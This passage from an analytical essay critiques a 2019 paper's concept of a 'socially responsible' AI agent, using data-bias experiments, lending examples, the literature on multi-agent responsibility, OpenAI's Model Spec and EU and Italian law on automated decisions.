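| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
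| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the disadvantaged group entirely made little difference in most cases. The COMPAS result is especially surprising because Black defendants make up about 60% of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file. (Ceccon and colleagues list white defendants as 60%, probably by mistake.) A plausible explanation is that variables such as prior convictions predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model trained on one group can be applied to the other.

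That did not hold for gender in the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census. A model trained without any women's records correctly identified 41% of high-earning women, down from 53%. But removing 80% of the women's records raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09, so a fairly small number of them was enough to keep the gap almost unchanged.

Mislabelling women did far more damage than removing them from the data. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap rose to 0.21, the same as removing every woman. When they relabelled all the high-earning women, the model correctly classified only 5% of them, compared with 60% of high-earning men.

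Proxies explain much of the difference between the datasets. The four pairs with a proxy strength above 0.9 had the four largest gaps when all the favourable labels were flipped. If the other variables reveal who is a woman, a model trained on the flipped labels can learn to predict low incomes for women alone. Removing the strongest proxies weakened the effect.

The COMPAS data have weak proxies, so the false labels affected everyone. The share of people correctly predicted not to reoffend fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so someone who checked only the gap would have missed how much worse the model had become for both.

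Ceccon and colleagues changed the number of records directly and usually found little effect, which weakens the 2019 paper's argument about disproportion. Their results support its argument about proxies, but not its method of detecting them by searching for correlations above 0.9. A more direct test is to train a model to predict the protected attribute from all the other variables together. The results also suggest that the paper, which discusses label bias in connection with annotators, should have measured it in its three datasets.

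Ceccon and colleagues go further and argue that when some labels are wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better for its members. The evidence for this is weaker. With 20% of the favourable labels flipped, leaving the group out reduced the average gap in six of the eight pairs, but the reduction was more than twice its standard deviation only for marital status. Leaving unmarried people out also helped when no labels were flipped.

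Artificial bias also differs from real bias. Ceccon and colleagues deleted people from the data at random, so those who remained were still typical of their group. In real data the missing people may be unusual, as when a lender has no records of the poorest applicants. The experiment is therefore a good test of unequal group sizes but a much weaker test of misrepresentation. Wrong labels in real data are also unlikely to be random, and flipping every favourable outcome is far more extreme than any error normally found in training data.

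Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased" only in the sense that they added no further bias. If police arrest Black people too readily, the COMPAS test data already contain that error, and the experiment cannot reveal it. It also cannot show how common label bias is in real systems. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend using scarce, good-quality data on disadvantaged groups to test models.

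### The wrong target in health care

Even a dataset with enough records and no clerical errors can lead to unfair decisions if the designer chose the wrong thing to predict. Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati describe a commercial system that helped decide which American patients should enter an intensive care programme. Obermeyer and Mullainathan found that, among equally sick patients, white people were significantly more likely than Black people to get a place. The system's risk score reflected the expected cost of treatment more than the patient's health, and cost depended heavily on wealth.

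Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one received $10,000 of care last year and the other received $6,000 because she could not afford more. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient higher. Both bills are correct, and adding more records of poor patients would only help the model predict their lower costs more accurately.

One of Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati's examples of how imbalance in data affects decisions is a system that ranked patients for a care programme. By their own account, though, the problem was what the system was set to predict. The programme was meant for the patients who most needed care, but the system ranked them by how much they were likely to cost. This is much like scoring Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner by the dirt it collects rather than by how clean the floor is.

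## What a socially responsible agent is

Vetrò and colleagues' second definition concerns a system's goals, which is where the care programme went wrong. They want the socially responsible agent to stand "in parallel" with the rational one, and they explain it in one sentence: "AI should be rational in augmenting social fairness." They do not say what social fairness is, how to measure an increase in it, or how to tell whether a system qualifies.

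Other works cite the paper, but none seems to have examined this definition closely. The most useful published arguments come from work on broader questions, such as whether software can be responsible for anything.

### Three readings

The definition can mean at least three things, and the paper contains support for each:

- **Fairness as part of the performance measure.** An agent that is "rational in augmenting" fairness presumably scores outcomes partly by how fair they are.
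- **Fairness as a limit on maximisation.** Vetrò and colleagues compare their principles to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human whatever its orders.
- **Responsibility as a duty of designers and institutions.** The paper ends by calling for a "community effort" to design agents responsibly.

To see how these differ, suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the lender in the earlier example. As before, the lender gains 100 if a loan is repaid and loses 500 if it isn't. In A, 60 applicants have a repayment probability of 0.9. In B, only 30 do. Everyone else has a probability of 0.8. On average, the lender gains 40 from a loan to a stronger applicant and loses 20 on a loan to a weaker one.

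| What the lender maximises | Approved in A | Approved in B | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 60 | 30 | 3,600 |
| Profit, minus 10 for each percentage point between the approval rates | 60 | 30 | 3,600 |
| Profit, minus 30 for each percentage point between the approval rates | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Profit, with equal approval rates required | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |

Including fairness in the performance measure means trading it off against the lender's profit. Narrowing the gap by one point requires one more weak loan in B, which costs the lender 20. A penalty of 10 per point is therefore too small to change the agent's decisions, while a penalty of 30 is enough to close the gap completely.

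A limit applies however much profit the lender loses, but it can have perverse results. If the weaker applicants had a repayment probability of 0.75, each loan to them would lose 50 on average. Approving 60 people in each group would earn 2,100, while approving 30 in each would earn 2,400. So the lender would meet the requirement by turning away 30 good applicants from A, without benefiting anyone in B.

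If responsibility is a duty of designers and institutions, the program itself might not change. The bank's managers would have to justify the cut-off, hear appeals and find out why fewer people in B are good risks. The reason may be local wages or hiring, which changing the program would not affect.

### Is the first definition enough?

The lender is a rational agent in every row of the table. Its performance measure can include fairness, just as the automated taxi's includes legality. An agent can also maximise its performance measure while choosing only among actions that meet a fairness requirement. So the first two readings do not logically require a second definition.

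A defender of Vetrò and colleagues could reply that the textbook definition leaves the choice of performance measure to the designer, and that this choice is the ethical question. An engineer who learns that AI means maximising a given score may never ask who chose it or who is worse off because of it. A second definition that mentions fairness would at least prompt those questions.

This is a good reason to teach engineers about performance measures. But it supports the third reading, that the people who choose the measure have a duty, more than it supports the idea of a new kind of agent.

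Russell later criticised the approach his textbook had helped to spread. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued against building machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a badly stated one more effectively. He proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from what people do.

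Russell's criticism overlaps with the 2019 paper's, but he was mainly worried about objectives that fail to express what people want. The lender's objective may express exactly what the lender wants and still disadvantage applicants in B. A machine that learned only the lender's preferences would keep refusing them. Russell recognised that a machine acting for many people has to weigh their preferences against one another, which again raises the question of what is fair.

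Peris and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education*, raise a different objection to the rational-agent model. They say it reflects utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total benefit, and so treats people as a collective whole. But the formula sums over possible outcomes, not people. A designer can give a low score to any outcome in which one group gets most of the loans, however large the total benefit. Their objection applies to many performance measures in use, but the definition of a rational agent doesn't require those measures.

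They are more persuasive on where an AI system's goals come from. They compare the human to an archer and the system to an arrow, which flies towards a target the archer chose. On this view, it would be odd to call the system socially responsible, though the human certainly could be.

### An earlier use of the name

Computer scientists had been using the term "socially responsible agents" for two decades before this paper. Jennings and Campos (1997) introduced it as a formal class of agent in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*. They were studying systems in which many programs work side by side. Their socially responsible agents kept their independence while drawing resources from the community and supplying resources to it. Vetrò and colleagues do not cite this work.

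Jennings and Campos's central rule was the Principle of Social Rationality. David, Sichman and Coelho (1999) quote it in *On being responsible*. Under this principle, a member of a responsible society may choose an action whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss. The joint benefit combines the agent's gain with the whole system's gain.

Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, turned the idea into a function for an agent to maximise. In slightly simplified notation, agent *i* gives each action *a* the score

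*W*ᵢ(*a*) = *w*₁*u*ᵢ(*a*) + *w*₂ Σₖ *u*ₖ(*a*)

Here *u*ᵢ is the agent's own utility, the sum is of its estimates of the other agents' utilities, and the two weights set how selfish or sociable it is. Hogg and Jennings tested the function in a simulated park where six fire chiefs could lend one another bulldozers. The park lost the least land when every chief gave equal weight to its own interests and the others'. Completely selfless chiefs did worse because they never asked for help.

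This is a precise version of the first reading, and it shows that an agent can be social and still maximise utility. Hogg and Jennings kept the social part separate because combining everything into a single utility function would hide how and why the agent reasons as it does. The same reason would apply to stating a lender's fairness goal separately from its profit goal, so that others can inspect it.

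However, joint benefit is a total, so it can rise while the worse-off lose. An action that gives 100 to a rich group and takes 60 from a poor one has a joint benefit greater than its joint loss. This may not matter for bulldozers, or for the programs that unload lorries at a warehouse in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents* (Kalenka and Jennings, 1999), but it matters a great deal for loans and probation. The earlier definition is much clearer than the 2019 paper's, but it describes cooperation and does not address justice between groups.

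David and colleagues objected to basing social responsibility on utility at all. They argued that this makes maximising a fixed goal, which the agent cannot set aside for other goals. They preferred rules about goals, such as one that lets an agent adopt another agent's goal when it knows that one of its own actions would achieve that goal. Vetrò and colleagues made a similar complaint about maximisation twenty years later, but David and colleagues also wrote down alternative rules.

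### Can software be responsible?

Calling software "responsible" may also help people escape blame. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) make this argument about the word "agent", saying that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents because blame can then fall on an opaque model instead of the company that built it. In their view, agency depends on accountability, meaning that others can judge an agent's conduct, grant it rights and hold it to duties. They found none of these in the definition of an agent in the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook.

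The word "responsible" seems even more open to this misuse. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that a socially responsible agent made the decision, the bank suggests that someone has already dealt with the ethical questions. The applicant still needs a person who can give reasons, correct an error and pay compensation.

In its White Paper, the Agency for Digital Italy similarly warned of a "flight of responsibility", in which officials blame algorithms for their own mistakes. It also asked whether a public decision-maker can transfer political responsibility to a system that represents nobody. Vetrò and colleagues borrow the White Paper's principles but leave out this warning. Their conclusion lists liability among the issues reviewed, but the body of the paper does not discuss it.

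Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, defend sharing responsibility with software. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour, so it does not require free will or consciousness. A system that works too fast for people to supervise each decision could have the role of carrying out its task ethically. They describe a proposed trading program that fits the second reading, because it would maximise profit subject to ethical conditions on where its capital comes from and where it goes.

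Even so, Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues accept that the humans who create, deploy and regulate these systems are ultimately responsible for them. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Both sides would hold the bank accountable for the applicant's rejection, but they disagree about whether it helps to say that the program has a responsibility too.

Lucas argued in *Socially Responsible (Moral) Autonomous Software Agents* that people ought to demand moral responsibility from software agents, but that existing agents lack it. If so, deploying them is a human decision. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* therefore concludes that if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an agent does, it will be because people chose to release it without knowing how it would behave.

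Vetrò and colleagues would probably agree, since they warn against letting rational agents decide in place of people. "Socially responsible" may just be shorthand, as in "socially responsible investment", where the duties belong to the fund's managers. "AI designed and used in a socially responsible way" would have been clumsier but less likely to mislead.

### The principles from the White Paper

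Vetrò and colleagues add principles from the White Paper to the definition. The most general is that AI must serve people and not the other way round. A footnote in the White Paper links this to Immanuel Kant's rule to treat people as ends and never merely as means. The principle would count against a system that exists only to extract fees from borrowers. It helps less when people's interests conflict, as when cheaper loans for applicants mean lower returns for savers.

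The White Paper then names three kinds of equity:

- **Procedural equity** means that procedures are not arbitrary.
- **Formal equity** means equal treatment for equal individuals or groups.
- **Substantive equity** means effectively removing economic and social obstacles.

Vetrò and colleagues write that a badly designed AI system may easily violate all three, but they do not mention that even a carefully designed one may be unable to satisfy all three at once. If the lender approves 60 people in each group, it lends to 30 weaker applicants in B and refuses all 40 weaker applicants in A. The weaker applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay, but the lender treats them differently because of their group. This violates formal equity between individuals for the sake of substantive equity.

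A single cut-off of 0.9 for everyone, by contrast, treats equal individuals equally, but B gets half as many loans as A, and whatever obstacles held its members back remain. The phrase "equal individuals or groups" does not specify which kind of equality should take priority when the two conflict.

Procedural equity also causes problems. Seventy applicants in B have the same repayment probability, 0.8, but the lender has only 30 loans for them. The lender therefore needs a way other than the score to choose among them, such as a lottery or order of application. Some people would consider a lottery arbitrary, others the fairest choice available.

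The lender could avoid these conflicts by approving everyone, but its average profit would fall to 1,400, and about 22 of the 110 weaker borrowers would default. A default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would have, so approving everyone would not clearly benefit people.

Another option is to change the terms of the loan. If a public fund covered 100 of the 500 that the lender loses on each default, the lender would break even on loans to weaker applicants and could approve 30 more people in B without reducing its profit. The fund would pay 600 on average, the same amount that the lender gives up in profit under equal approval rates. Someone has to bear this cost, and the principles don't specify who.

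The White Paper's wording on substantive equity closely follows Article 3 of the Italian constitution, which gives the Republic the duty to remove economic and social obstacles to equality. The White Paper is about public administration, where the state runs the system and has that duty. Vetrò and colleagues apply the principle to lenders and employers without asking whether private firms have the same duty.

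Finally, Vetrò et al. call universal human rights the "ultimate reference" for AI decisions about people. A right against discrimination clearly forbids refusing B's applicants because of their group, but it is much less clear that the right forbids applying the same cut-off to all applicants when most of B's fail to reach it.

### Comparison with OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now guides its models by general values too. In October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, would follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasoned that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

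All three readings of the 2019 definition have a counterpart in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means both respecting firm safety boundaries and weighing the foreseeable consequences of an action. OpenAI also states that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, so it is clearly the company answerable for those choices.

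The main difference is whom the system serves. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and none of the five values is fairness between groups. A lender that asked for help maximising profit would be a user whose intent counts. The rejected applicants would have to rely mainly on harm minimisation and care for protection, where care includes attention to affected people's circumstances.

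Unlike OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions, the 2019 paper has no rule for conflicts between its principles. Even with a chain of command, general values are hard to apply. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The 2019 paper has the same weakness, since almost every reader would already object to the injustices it uses as examples.

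### The research agenda

In a brief agenda, Vetrò and colleagues call on research communities to involve a wide range of people in a debate about what kind of society they want to build, and only then to work out how humans and AI should cooperate. This order makes sense because a programmer cannot equalise approval rates until someone has decided that they should be equal. But the paper does not suggest how to hold the debate, or how to reach a decision if people still disagree at the end.

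The paper also names problems that need work across law, ethics and computing, including opacity. Trade secrecy often hides a system's data and code, and the paper mentions French efforts to promote open data and open code in response. But publishing the code would not be enough to give a rejected applicant an explanation, because even the programmers of a neural network may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a result.

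Privacy conflicts with outside scrutiny because the records that would let outsiders check a lender for discrimination also contain details of people's lives. Vetrò and colleagues add that organisations often reuse data for purposes nobody foresaw, especially in health research, which makes it hard for people to give informed consent at the start.

### The law

Vetrò and colleagues write that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits making decisions with legal effects without significant human intervention. This is broadly right, but the article also covers decisions that affect a person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

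The paper leaves out the article's exceptions, which allow a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, state her case and contest the decision. Human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person involved has a real influence on it. A clerk who only types in the application does not count, although the paper implies that human involvement in any phase of the processing is enough.

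Two of the paper's references need correcting. It cites "Article 29" of the official guidelines on automated decisions, but the Article 29 Working Party is the body that wrote them. The duty to give people meaningful information about the logic of a decision comes mainly from Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. The paper is right that this duty means explaining the logic without disclosing the whole algorithm.

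Article 22 has since become more important for lending. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The article can therefore apply to a credit agency even when a bank makes the final choice.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the paper's concern about data. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to build such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them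 to as late as December 2027.

Article 10 would help with the clerk's error in the first lending example, where the records understated how many borrowers repaid. It would do much less for group B, whose repayment probabilities are correct. The lender could meet every requirement for accurate and representative data and still approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other.

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, keeps responsibility with people, as the critics of "responsible" software would want. Public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the official who decides remains solely responsible for the outcome. In the courts, only judges may interpret the law, assess the evidence and issue rulings.
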